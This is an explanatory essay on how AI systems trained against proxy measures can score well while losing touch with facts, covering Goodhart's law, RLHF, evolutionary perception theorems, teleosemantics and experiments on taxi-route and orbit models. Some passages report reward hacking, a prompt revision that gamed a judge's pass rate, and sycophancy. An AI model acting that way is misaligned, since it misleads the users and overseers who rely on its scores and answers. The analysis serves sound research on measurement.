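# Whether a system trained on a stand-in for the world can lose touch with the facts and still score well

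## What it means to score well and lose touch with the facts

Most AI systems now in use get their behaviour from training, not from rules written by a programmer. In each round of training, the system produces an output, such as a prediction, a reply or a move in a game. A scoring procedure gives that output a number, and the training software then adjusts the system's internal settings slightly to make higher-scoring kinds of output more probable. After many rounds, the system behaves in whatever way the adjustments favoured, whether or not anyone intended it.

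The training environment and the measure steer the training loop. The environment consists of the data, simulated worlds, graders and tasks that the system encounters. The measure is the number that training pushes up, such as accuracy, reward or user ratings. Both are proxies that developers use in place of something they care about more but can't easily observe. A company that wants a helpful assistant can't measure helpfulness directly, so it collects ratings. It also can't train the assistant in next year's offices, so it uses last year's documents and a simulated office. These proxies are often good enough to produce a useful system, but a system can also keep scoring well on them while what it says or internally registers depends less and less on the facts.

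### How developers train language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of existing text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did. Developers report the result as loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token) or as perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Lower is better for both, and a model that gives every actual token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training such a predictor on a very large body of data. But the score measures how well the model predicts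 the text, so it reflects the world only as far as the text does. If the text often repeats a popular error, a model gets a better loss by giving that error a high probability.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more frequent. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. The research group Epoch AI found strong growth in tasks that imitate office work, such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets or navigating customer-database software. The people it interviewed consistently worried about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by gaming the grader. Anthropic alone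 has thousands of these training environments. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that the company has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

For many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, nobody can write down what makes a good answer, so no program can do the grading. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's opinions instead. People rate or compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the main model is trained to score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the reward model is only a proxy for what people prefer. Under strong optimisation, the learned reward can keep rising while people's actual preference for the outputs levels off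 or falls.

Scoring well while losing touch with the facts is a form of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the simplest, the measure M equals the goal G plus noise. Anyone who picks the cases with the highest M picks partly for high G and partly for lucky noise, so G falls predictably short of M in those cases. This happens with any measure that isn't exact. In the second mechanism, selection reaches extreme cases where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. In the third, an intervention breaks the link between them, as when a teacher improves grades by altering them. In the fourth, someone with different aims exploits the measure.

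An inexact measure does not always do harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant always gives the wrong number but still ranks every output correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no damage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also focuses on ranking, and calls a reward misspecified whenever the proxy does not rank outputs as the developers' real objective would. Wahi notes that this real objective is somewhat idealised, because in practice a researcher checks one imperfect instrument against another.

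Pretraining loss, the score from next-token prediction, is a recent example of a measure that is informative as long as nobody has a reason to manipulate it. Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use it to set common limits on their models. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One of them, according to 凤凰网, is that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model got no weaker, and so stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that different ways of cutting text into tokens give different scores, which makes companies hard to compare.

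### Testing whether an output depends on a fact

If it rains one day in twenty, a radio forecaster who predicts "dry" every evening for the next day will be right 95% of the time, even though the forecasts don't depend on the weather. A counterfactual test can reveal this, unlike the accuracy score. The tester changes a fact, lets any inputs that carry information about it change accordingly, keeps all other inputs fixed, and checks whether the output changes. For a program that summarises contracts, a tester could change the price in the contract from 10,000 to 90,000 and keep the user's question the same. If the summary still gives 10,000, it doesn't depend on the price in the contract.

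The tie to the facts is the degree to which outputs, or internal states, would change in this way. For a yes-or-no fact, we can measure it as the probability that the forecaster says "rain" when rain is coming minus the probability that they say "rain" when it isn't, all else equal. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and the one who always says "dry" scores 0.

The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that to know something, a person must hold a belief that is sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* illustrates this with a traveller who sees a mirage in the desert and concludes that there is water at that spot. There happens to be water there, so the belief is true, but the traveller would have held it on the same grounds if there had been none.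 Nozick also required that the person would believe the proposition if it were true, which Dacela gives as the adherence condition. The method of forming the belief must stay the same in both cases, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out. For an AI system, that means comparing the same trained model, with the same tools, when the proposition is true and when it is false.

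Most philosophers now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. Their main complaint is that it absurdly implies that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon. He lacks the second piece of knowledge, on this view, because a victim of the demon would believe exactly what he believes. The complaint has little force when sensitivity is used only to test whether a belief depends on the facts. George's belief about the demon doesn't vary with whether there is a demon, and whether it still counts as knowledge is a separate question.

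An example from Saul Kripke poses a harder problem for the test. A driver passes through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. Suppose the fakes are always green and real barns always red. The driver's belief "there is a red barn" then passes the test, while "there is a barn" can fail it, although the driver knows no more about one than the other. The result depends on how the tester words the fact and what the tester replaces it with, so anyone who claims that a system has lost touch with the facts needs to say which facts.

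Whether a model stays in touch with a fact also depends on when the fact arises. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes between the constraint a language model inherits from its training text and the live routes by which a new fact can reach its output. If a river had been a different length, books would have given that length and the model would very likely have learned it. But if the river floods this morning, the flood can't affect the output of a model whose training ended last year unless the model has a search tool or a sensor, or a user mentions the flood.

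### Representation and report

The forecaster can wrongly say "dry" for two reasons. The forecaster may not check the barometer and so have no idea what is coming, or may read it, expect rain and say "dry" anyway. Listeners hear the same forecast in both cases, but the remedies differ. A better barometer won't help if the forecaster already expects rain and says otherwise.

An AI system's representations are what it internally registers about the world, and its reports are what it says. Saying that a system registers a fact does not imply that it believes anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model may store information in its internal states without those states being knowledge. A belief is correct only if it is true, but not every representation is held to that standard. Training a system for a goal other than truth does not necessarily make its representations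 poor. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it a live hypothesis that language models track truth as a means to their goal, much as humans do in some domains even though natural selection favoured reproduction.

Reynolds describes a device that detects its own errors but doesn't change what it does in response. A thermometer has a monitor that compares its readings with an independent standard and correctly raises an alert when they drift, but everybody ignores the alerts.

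It also matters whether a system lost its tie to the facts or never had one. A forecaster may never have learned to read a barometer because nothing in training required it, or may have read it carefully for a year and then drifted towards what listeners liked to hear. A single score at the end of training can't distinguish these cases, but running the counterfactual test before and after the training in question can. Because an exploit can be present from the beginning, Wahi recommends a similar comparison for proxy scores, subtracting the gap between proxy and true reward in the starting model from the gap in the optimised one.

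### How the measure and the facts part

Whether the forecaster keeps tracking the weather depends on how the listeners pay. If they pay a flat eight coins every evening for a pleasant voice and never check the forecast against the next day's weather, a forecaster who ignores the weather earns as much as one who studies it. If reading the barometer takes any trouble, the forecaster then has a reason to stop. A small difference in pay can have the same effect. Suppose the listeners check every forecast and pay one coin for each correct one. Over a hundred days, 95 of them dry, a perfect forecaster earns 100 coins and one who always says "dry" earns 95. The extra five coins may not be worth the trouble.

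Now suppose that listeners tip at once, ten coins for "dry" and six for "rain", because they like good news, and take back two coins the next day if the forecast was wrong. When rain is certain, the truth earns six coins and the falsehood eight. This measure is adverse, in that a false output sometimes scores higher than a true one. Raising the penalty to five coins fixes the problem when rain is certain, because the falsehood then earns only five, but not when rain is uncertain. If the chance of rain is q, "dry" earns 10 − 5q on average and "rain" earns 6 − 5(1 − q), or 1 + 5q, so "dry" pays better whenever q is below 0.9. A forecaster who wants the most coins will therefore say "dry" even when the chance of rain is 80%. The forecaster still has to read the barometer closely to tell which forecast will earn more, so its representation of the weather can stay excellent even as its reports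 become unreliable.

RLHF can produce an adverse measure of this sort if raters prefer answers that agree with them or sound confident. Reynolds observes that rater approval is itself a fact, and that a model may follow it very closely. He writes that the system "accurately tracks the wrong target" when it is sycophantic, meaning that it habitually tells users what they want to hear.

The measure can also be sound. Suppose the listeners pay only for correct forecasts. The forecaster works in a valley where rain always comes with a west wind, learns to watch the wind, and is right every day. Because of this record, a station on the far side of the mountains hires the forecaster. The west wind is dry there, so the forecaster, still using the same method, is now wrong much of the time. This is a misfit, a difference between the training environment and the place where the system is used that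 makes the trained behaviour wrong there.

The forecaster's case is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. In their account, selecting on the measure leads to the new regime, whereas the forecaster got there by changing jobs, without any optimisation. No score from the valley could have revealed the problem beforehand, because wind and rain always occurred together there. A tester would have had to separate them deliberately, which is why Reynolds uses perturbation, or deliberate changes to the conditions, to tell robust success from a lucky fit.

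### Four questions for each case

Real cases are messier than the forecaster's, and more than one of these things can happen in the same system. Four questions help sort them out: what did people measure, which fact did the measure stand for, how did the measure stop matching the fact, and who was harmed? The last question is easy to forget. An animal that misjudges its surroundings is the one that goes hungry or dies, but when an AI system is wrong, most of the harm falls on its users, third parties and its developer.

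Wahi reports a small case from a system in production. The pass rate, the share of the system's written rationales that a judge accepted, stood in for how well the system did its task, which included identifying defects. An automatic revision of the system's instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Anyone who took the higher pass rate as evidence of better inspection would bear the consequences of that mistake.

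## Natural selection and the beetles that court beer bottles

In September 1981 two entomologists, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, came across male jewel beetles trying to mate with "stubbies", short 375 ml beer bottles, at Dongara in Western Australia. The beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, is golden brown and about 4 cm long. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* explains that males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large females, which can't fly.

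Gwynne and Rentz then set four stubbies side by side on open ground, where passing males could see them. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their account. Two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and a total of six males mounted bottles. They stayed until the researchers moved them.

In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggested two cues: the colour of the glass and the light reflected from the small bumps (tubercles) on its surface. A trial with stubbies alone can't separate their effects, so the explanation is tentative. The harm to the males is clearer. One clung to his bottle while ants bit his genitals. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled ants dragging beetles off the glass and pieces of many dead beetles lying around the more attractive bottles.

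Natural selection acted as a measure for the beetles, although nobody chose it, because males that left more offspring passed on more of their habits. A male needed to tell whether a female was there, and a brown, bumpy, shiny surface was a good sign of one until people littered the landscape with bottles. This is a misfit, because the surroundings changed while the male's rule for finding females stayed the same. The male himself is harmed, since he loses time and sometimes his life.

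The link between a male beetle's courtship and the facts can weaken even if the beetle doesn't change. Suppose a male used to court every female he passed and nothing else. The probability that he courted an object was 1 if it was a female and 0 if it wasn't, a difference of 1. If bottles now make up 30% of the other objects he passes, and he courts every bottle, the second probability rises to 0.3 and the difference falls to 0.7.

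Selection may be slow to correct the males' attraction to bottles. Gwynne told Live Science that he had never heard of a female making such a mistake, and explained that sperm takes little energy to produce, so an occasional error does a male little harm. A male with a stricter rule for recognizing females might also miss real ones.

A male beetle's score drops as soon as he prefers a bottle, though, because a bottle produces no offspring. A more radical claim is that natural selection can favour animals whose perception never matched the world.

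### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues made the mathematical case for that claim in 2021, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They imagine two animals taking turns to choose territories that contain different amounts of a resource. Neither animal can observe the amount directly. Each territory produces a sensory state, and several amounts can produce the same one. Both animals have the same senses, and both know how common each amount is and how much fitness (success in surviving and reproducing) it brings.

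The "Truth" player uses this information to find the most probable state of the world for each sensory state, then chooses the territory where that world state has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" player averages the payoff over every world state that could have caused the sensation. If P(w | x) is the probability of world state w given sensation x, and f(w) is the payoff of w, this player picks the x with the highest sum of f(w) × P(w | x) over all w.

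In the paper's numerical example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3 units of fitness. The players choose between two stimuli, which might be smells. The first smell has probabilities of 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13 of coming from the three foods, and the second has probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The Truth player considers only the most likely source of each smell, so it treats the first as the food worth 4 and the second as the food worth 3. It chooses the first, which brings an average of (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5 units. The Fitness-only player chooses the second, which brings an average of 4 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 6.6 units, because it takes into account the one-in-five chance of the food worth 20.

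The theorem generalises this. Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth if it does at least as well against either kind of opponent and better against at least one. In a very large population, Truth then dies out. Over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, Prakash and colleagues put the probability of strict domination at no less than (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of sensory states. This minimum is one third for four states and 90% for 21.

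Fitness-only's first choice can't have a lower expected payoff, since by definition it picks the territory with the highest one. The two strategies tie only when both players prefer the same territory. In the proof, the estimated frequency of ties is the n ways to agree divided by the n(n − 1)/2 ways to pair territories, or 2/(n − 1).

That count is only reasonable if payoffs are nearly arbitrary. Prakash and colleagues allow functions that jump anywhere, so one amount of water could be excellent and one drop more could be useless. In most natural settings, similar amounts have similar payoffs, so a territory whose most probable amount is good will usually have a good average payoff too, and the two players will often agree. The paper has a better argument for payoffs that rise and then fall, as they do with water, since either too little or too much can kill.

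The name "Truth" also gives the losing player too much credit. Both players start from the same probabilities about the world, but Truth considers only the most likely state and ignores the others. An animal that represented all the probabilities accurately and chose by average payoff would make exactly the same choices as the Fitness-only player. The example therefore shows that Truth loses because it ignores uncertainty, not because it tracks the facts.

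Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the paper, draws a much larger conclusion. In his interface theory, perception resembles a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide what goes on inside the machine. He writes that the theorem refutes an assumption shared by most models of perception, that space, time and shape are suitable terms for describing objective reality. But the proof compares two ways of choosing, given a world with definite states, and doesn't show which terms describe those states.

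### One pair of eyes, many tasks

Perceiving payoff can still beat perceiving quantity when an animal has very few percepts. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. In its illustrative payoff function, eleven levels of salinity have payoffs for egg-laying of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. Suppose the frog can see only two colours. It must choose between two randomly picked pools of different salinity, and it takes the one whose colour has the higher average payoff.

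If the colours mean "low salt" (levels 1 to 5) and "high salt" (levels 6 to 11), they barely help the frog choose where to lay eggs, because the average payoffs are 9.2 and 11. If one colour instead means "good for eggs" (levels 4 to 8) and the other covers both extremes, the average payoffs are 17.6 and 4. Over all 55 pairs of pools, the frog that sees quantity averages 10.7 per choice and the one that sees payoff averages 13.9.

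But the frogs also eat, and in the same example from Berke and colleagues, the best fly larvae live in fresh water. Suppose feeding is worth 10 points at the freshest level, 9 at the next, and so on down to 0. Pools that are good for eggs then average 5 points for feeding, and so do all the others, so the payoff frog can't tell from its colours which pools have better food.

| What the two colours mean | One egg-laying choice | One feeding choice | One egg-laying and three feeding choices |
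|---|---|---|---|
| Low salt / high salt | 10.7 | 6.5 | 30.2 |
| Good / bad for eggs | 13.9 | 5.0 | 28.9 |

With two meals for each laying, the payoff frog would still be slightly ahead. With three, the frog that sees quantity wins.

Berke and colleagues simulated this kind of contest. A thousand animals saw each of eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green, made 100 choices each, and left offspring in proportion to their earnings. Mutations occasionally changed which amounts had which colour. The researchers called a perceptual system veridical, or truthful, if its colours followed the order of the amounts, with all the reds at one end and all the greens at the other. After 1,500 generations with a single task, a veridical system was the most common type in only 8% of runs. That share was 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

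The variety of tasks mattered as well as their number. Two tasks produced veridical systems in every run when their payoff curves overlapped by only about 10%, and in 91% of runs when they overlapped by half. The standard for "veridical" is modest, since an animal that can only tell "low" from "high" meets it.

The result also requires that perception stay the same whatever the animal is doing. If a pool could look different to a hungry frog and a pregnant one, perception could be distorted in a different useful way for each task. Berke and colleagues cite visual illusions as evidence that human perception is not so flexible, since two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that this view of perception is controversial, and that Hoffman's theory may suit animals with few goals, such as beetles.

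Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* replaces the simulations with a proof. If an animal has the same percept for two states of the world, its expected error rises in proportion to the squared difference between their payoffs, averaged over all the animal's tasks. Salinity levels 4 and 8 both have a payoff of 15 for laying eggs, so a frog that only laid eggs could have the same percept for both without any added error. For feeding, their payoffs are 7 and 3. If three quarters of the frog's choices are about food and the rest are about eggs, the average is ¾ × 16 + ¼ × 0 = 12, so having the same percept for both levels now adds to its expected error.

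The best perception therefore keeps every distinction that the tasks require, if there are enough percepts, and can drop the rest. If there are too few, it favours distinctions that matter often or a lot. Dalla Riva treats the result of Prakash and colleagues as the limiting case of a single task. The proof also accounts for the beetle, since a male that could not tell females from bottles was no worse off while there were no bottles.

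An earlier objection, which Dalla Riva takes from the psychologist Barton Anderson, applies even to a single need. Animals correct their own condition as well as choose among pools. A frog that perceives only "bad" can't tell whether to look for fresher or saltier water. To get back to the middle, it has to perceive which side it is on.

Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that fitness beats truth only where an animal has very few possible actions. A bee landing on a flower must choose among many movements at every moment, and an error about distance can kill it. Worden concludes that animals' models of nearby space are nearly as good as their senses allow. Part of his evidence is informal, such as how fast and precisely tiny insects land, but the point about actions fits the other replies. Success at one narrow task gives little assurance of accuracy, and success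 at many different tasks gives much more, but only for the distinctions that those tasks use. Recent theorems about what competent agents must model reach a similar conclusion.

### What a state is about

The male on the bottle may not have been wrong about anything. He may have correctly detected a brown, bumpy, shiny surface that was useless to him. To say that he made an error, we need a reason to think that his brain state was about females.

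Teleosemantics offers one. It belongs to a family of theories that try to explain how mental states can be about things without assuming anything beyond the natural world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes. These theories start from biological function. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but pumping is their function because only pumping helped the owners of past hearts survive. In the same way, a state represents whatever natural selection, or learning, shaped it to track. Just as a heart that fails to pump still has pumping as its function, a state can be about females even when no female is present.

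Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first versions in 1984, distinguished between the producer of a signal and its consumer. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys that give different alarm calls for different predators. They run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. The leopard call means "leopard" because running into a tree is the right response to a leopard. Likewise, the beetle's mating behaviour needs a female to succeed, so the state that triggers it represents a female and is false when a bottle triggers it.

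Other philosophers, including Karen Neander, put more weight on what the detector itself evolved to respond to. On their view, the beetle's state would be about a certain kind of surface, and he would perceive the bottle correctly. The disagreement matters for language models, where the gap between the cue and the thing it stands for is wider.

Neither version implies that a state is usually right. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that an animal may be better off raising many false alarms about predators, since missing one predator can be fatal. The alarms are still about predators even if most of them are false.

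### Do language models represent the world or what people write about it?

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this theory to language models. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world without a person to interpret them, and set two conditions. The states must carry information about those things, and they must have acquired the function of carrying it. The first condition is easy to meet, because people wrote the training text partly in response to the world. Similarly, most people have never seen enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

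The second condition needs a history of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training provides one. Coelho Mollo and Millière find it most clearly in training on human preferences. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers only for factual accuracy, and training makes the more accurate answers more probable. This strengthens internal states that help the model get facts right, and tracking those facts becomes the states' function. *Are language models rational?* similarly argues that fine-tuning, the further training after pretraining, can make truth the standard for a model's internal states.

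In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that a procedure as relatively marginal as fine-tuning should make the difference between meaning and its absence, when pretraining produces most of what is impressive about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because a simple animal can have states that are about its food, while a complex machine can produce impressive output without any such states. In a later post about their paper, they add that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, which weakens Grindrod's premise that it is marginal.

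A more serious weakness in the example of the judges is that it assumes they are accurate. Suppose raters compare answers to 100 questions and hold false beliefs about ten of them. A model that always gives the true answer wins 90 comparisons against a false one, but a model that always gives the answer raters believe wins all 100, so training favours the second. The same applies to helpfulness, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also count as a standard set by the world. Someone rating instructions for mending a bicycle usually judges whether they look as if they would work, without trying them.

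*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, holds that the internal features of a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. Cojocariu (2026) similarly objects, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, that teleosemantics gained its credibility from creatures that natural selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. On this account, a language model's connection to the world comes from its raters.

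The answer depends on which outcomes selection rewarded. An intermediary alone doesn't settle it, since a male beetle sees even a real female through light and colour, and monkeys that hear an alarm call may never see the leopard. Courting bottles never produced offspring, so only real females can explain why the beetle's response exists. A model, however, is rewarded for a false answer if raters believe it. Where raters rely on what they already think, their beliefs therefore explain the model's training better than the facts do, and the ICML paper has the stronger case.

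The comparison with the beetles is weaker when the grader checks the answers. If raters look up each answer in a reliable source, or a program runs the model's code to see whether it works, repeating a widely shared false belief no longer raises the model's score. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that, in fine-tuning generally, when people reject an answer because of what it means, its meaning is part of the cause of the model's later behaviour. Training of this kind can lead a model to track truth, but only as far as the people or programs giving the scores can recognise it.

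Pretraining is harder to judge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that there are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a simple program could identify what was on each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered that activity as if a piece had changed sides, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position, so the model was evidently using something like a board.

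However, the experiment can't show whether pretraining favours the world over the text, because in Othello the list of moves completely determines the position, so the two never conflict. Ordinary text contains errors, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting those too. The consumer test also favours the text, since the output succeeds when it matches the next word. A pretrained model may well track real situations where this helps it predict text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim about pretraining to certain domains. But the ICML paper is right that success is measured against the text.

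Cameras and robot bodies do not necessarily change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks instructions into simple actions. Its developers did not train the language model further on whether those actions succeeded, so on the teleosemantic view the body added nothing to what the model's states are about. The later system RT-2 learned from robot data to turn images and instructions into movements, and success in the physical world could shape its states.

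Deciding what a state represents does not settle how reliable it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model that, by coincidence, has exactly the same internal settings as a trained one. According to their theory, its states represent nothing because it has no history of selection. But it would give the same answers as the trained model, including the same mistakes.

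## Accurate predictions from a false map: taxi routes and planetary orbits

When researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal board, its moves changed to match, so its good predictions rested on something like the real game. Other models predict just as well from a much less accurate picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models gave nearly perfect directions, but those directions implied streets that could not exist.

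### Directions without a map

The researchers used public records of where New York taxis picked up and dropped off passengers. They turned each ride into a sequence that gave the origin, the destination, and then a compass direction for each move between intersections. The real network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the researchers trained the models only on the sequences. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under randomly varied traffic, and a third from random walks around the city.

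All three models passed the usual tests. The direction each model rated most probable was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of complete routes were valid, and the first model found the shortest route in 97% of cases. A linear probe, a simple program that tries to read a fact from a model's internal activity, identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

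Checking whether a system's next moves are legal is a lenient test. In one variant of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A system that ignores the facts therefore scores nearly as well on this test as one that uses them.

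The researchers therefore tested whether each model treated two routes as equivalent when they led to the same intersection and had the same final destination. Any continuation legal after one route is legal after the other. They sampled up to 30 continuations, and a model failed if it accepted even one of them after the first route but not after the second. The shortest-route model passed 10% of the time, the varied-traffic model 5% and the random-walk model 50%.

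Vafa and colleagues had each model produce 6,400 routes between random intersections, then drew a map of the streets those routes implied. An algorithm kept every intersection in its true place and followed each route step by step. It drew the real street if one ran in the direction the model gave. Otherwise it added a made-up one, choosing the end point that let the route continue as long as possible. It allowed only one street in each direction from an intersection, limited the number and length of streets, and left out any route that it couldn't fit within these limits.

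The maps contained streets labelled northwest that led east, and flyovers crossing other streets. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes hundreds of streets crisscrossing on top of the real grid. Occasional errors by a model with a good map can't explain this, because when the researchers corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate, the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one. But the algorithm made these maps from the models' outputs, and nobody found such a map inside a model.

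### What a detour does

Keyon Vafa told MIT that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In the experiment itself, the researchers replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, with a fixed probability at each step, and the model continued from there. This table shows the share of valid routes when they picked the replacement at random.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
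|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest in varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The fall to 69% is worse than it looks. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, and 0.99 to the power of 38 is 0.68, so about two thirds of routes at the 1% setting had no detour. A single detour was apparently enough to make most of the other routes fail.

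The random-walk model's performance hardly dropped until detours made up most of the route, although its map was also full of impossible streets. An incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. Whether training included the situations that a detour creates seems to have mattered more. Random walks contain many wrong turns, which never appear in shortest routes.

The same pattern appeared in Othello. A model trained on championship games made legal moves until the researchers began replacing some of its moves. With 1% of moves replaced, it completed only 66% of games legally, compared with 99% for a model trained on random games. Vafa attributes the difference to random players also making the bad moves that champions avoid. This agrees with the simulations by Berke and colleagues, in which animals with many different tasks evolved more truthful perception.

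### Planets without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that predicts planetary orbits well has also learned the law that explains them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides.

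They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to predict where each planet would be next. The transformer was an excellent predictor, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that each planet stays where it is. Its R², the share of the variation in positions that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999. That figure alone is not very impressive, because planets move so little between observations that the same guess would have an R² of about 0.998, judging from the errors in the paper.

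### The inductive bias probe

To look beyond the predictions, the researchers tested the model's inductive bias, which is how it generalises from a few examples. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa illustrates their simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves, and a model learns to predict the calls.

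1. The researchers decide which facts should matter. Here the only one is which pad the frog is on.
2. They give each pad a random label, 0 or 1. They then take 100 sequences of calls and mark each with the label of the pad where the frog ends up.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the trained model on these 100 examples and record its guesses for new sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original model each time.
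5. They compare the guesses for pairs of sequences. From the first pad, "right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both lead to the second pad, so a model that generalises by pad will always give them the same label. Sequences that end on different pads should often get different labels.

The probe checks only whether the guesses depend on the pad, not whether each guess is correct, because the examples may not cover every pad. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same pad consistently and 0.68 for telling different pads apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

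For the orbits, the relevant facts were the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels were random linear functions of these. The researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true values directly. The transformer should have given two situations similar labels whenever the oracle did, but it often gave different labels to similar situations. It also often gave similar labels to very different situations.

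A more concrete test used Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They ran symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the transformer's predictions. The search returned a different formula each time, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance, and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

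The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem. They all came from the same fine-tuned model, with a different random selection of 1,000 predictions for each. A search of this kind returns a formula for any set of numbers, so the result shows that the predictions followed no simple law, not that the model contained five laws. The oracle also had an advantage because it was told the masses. The transformer had to infer them from the motion, which is hard because a planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled moments from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

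Another of their tests avoids the problem. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the direction of the force as well as its strength for the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. They rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the effect of mass. The correct force always points at the sun, but the transformer still predicted the force vectors poorly.

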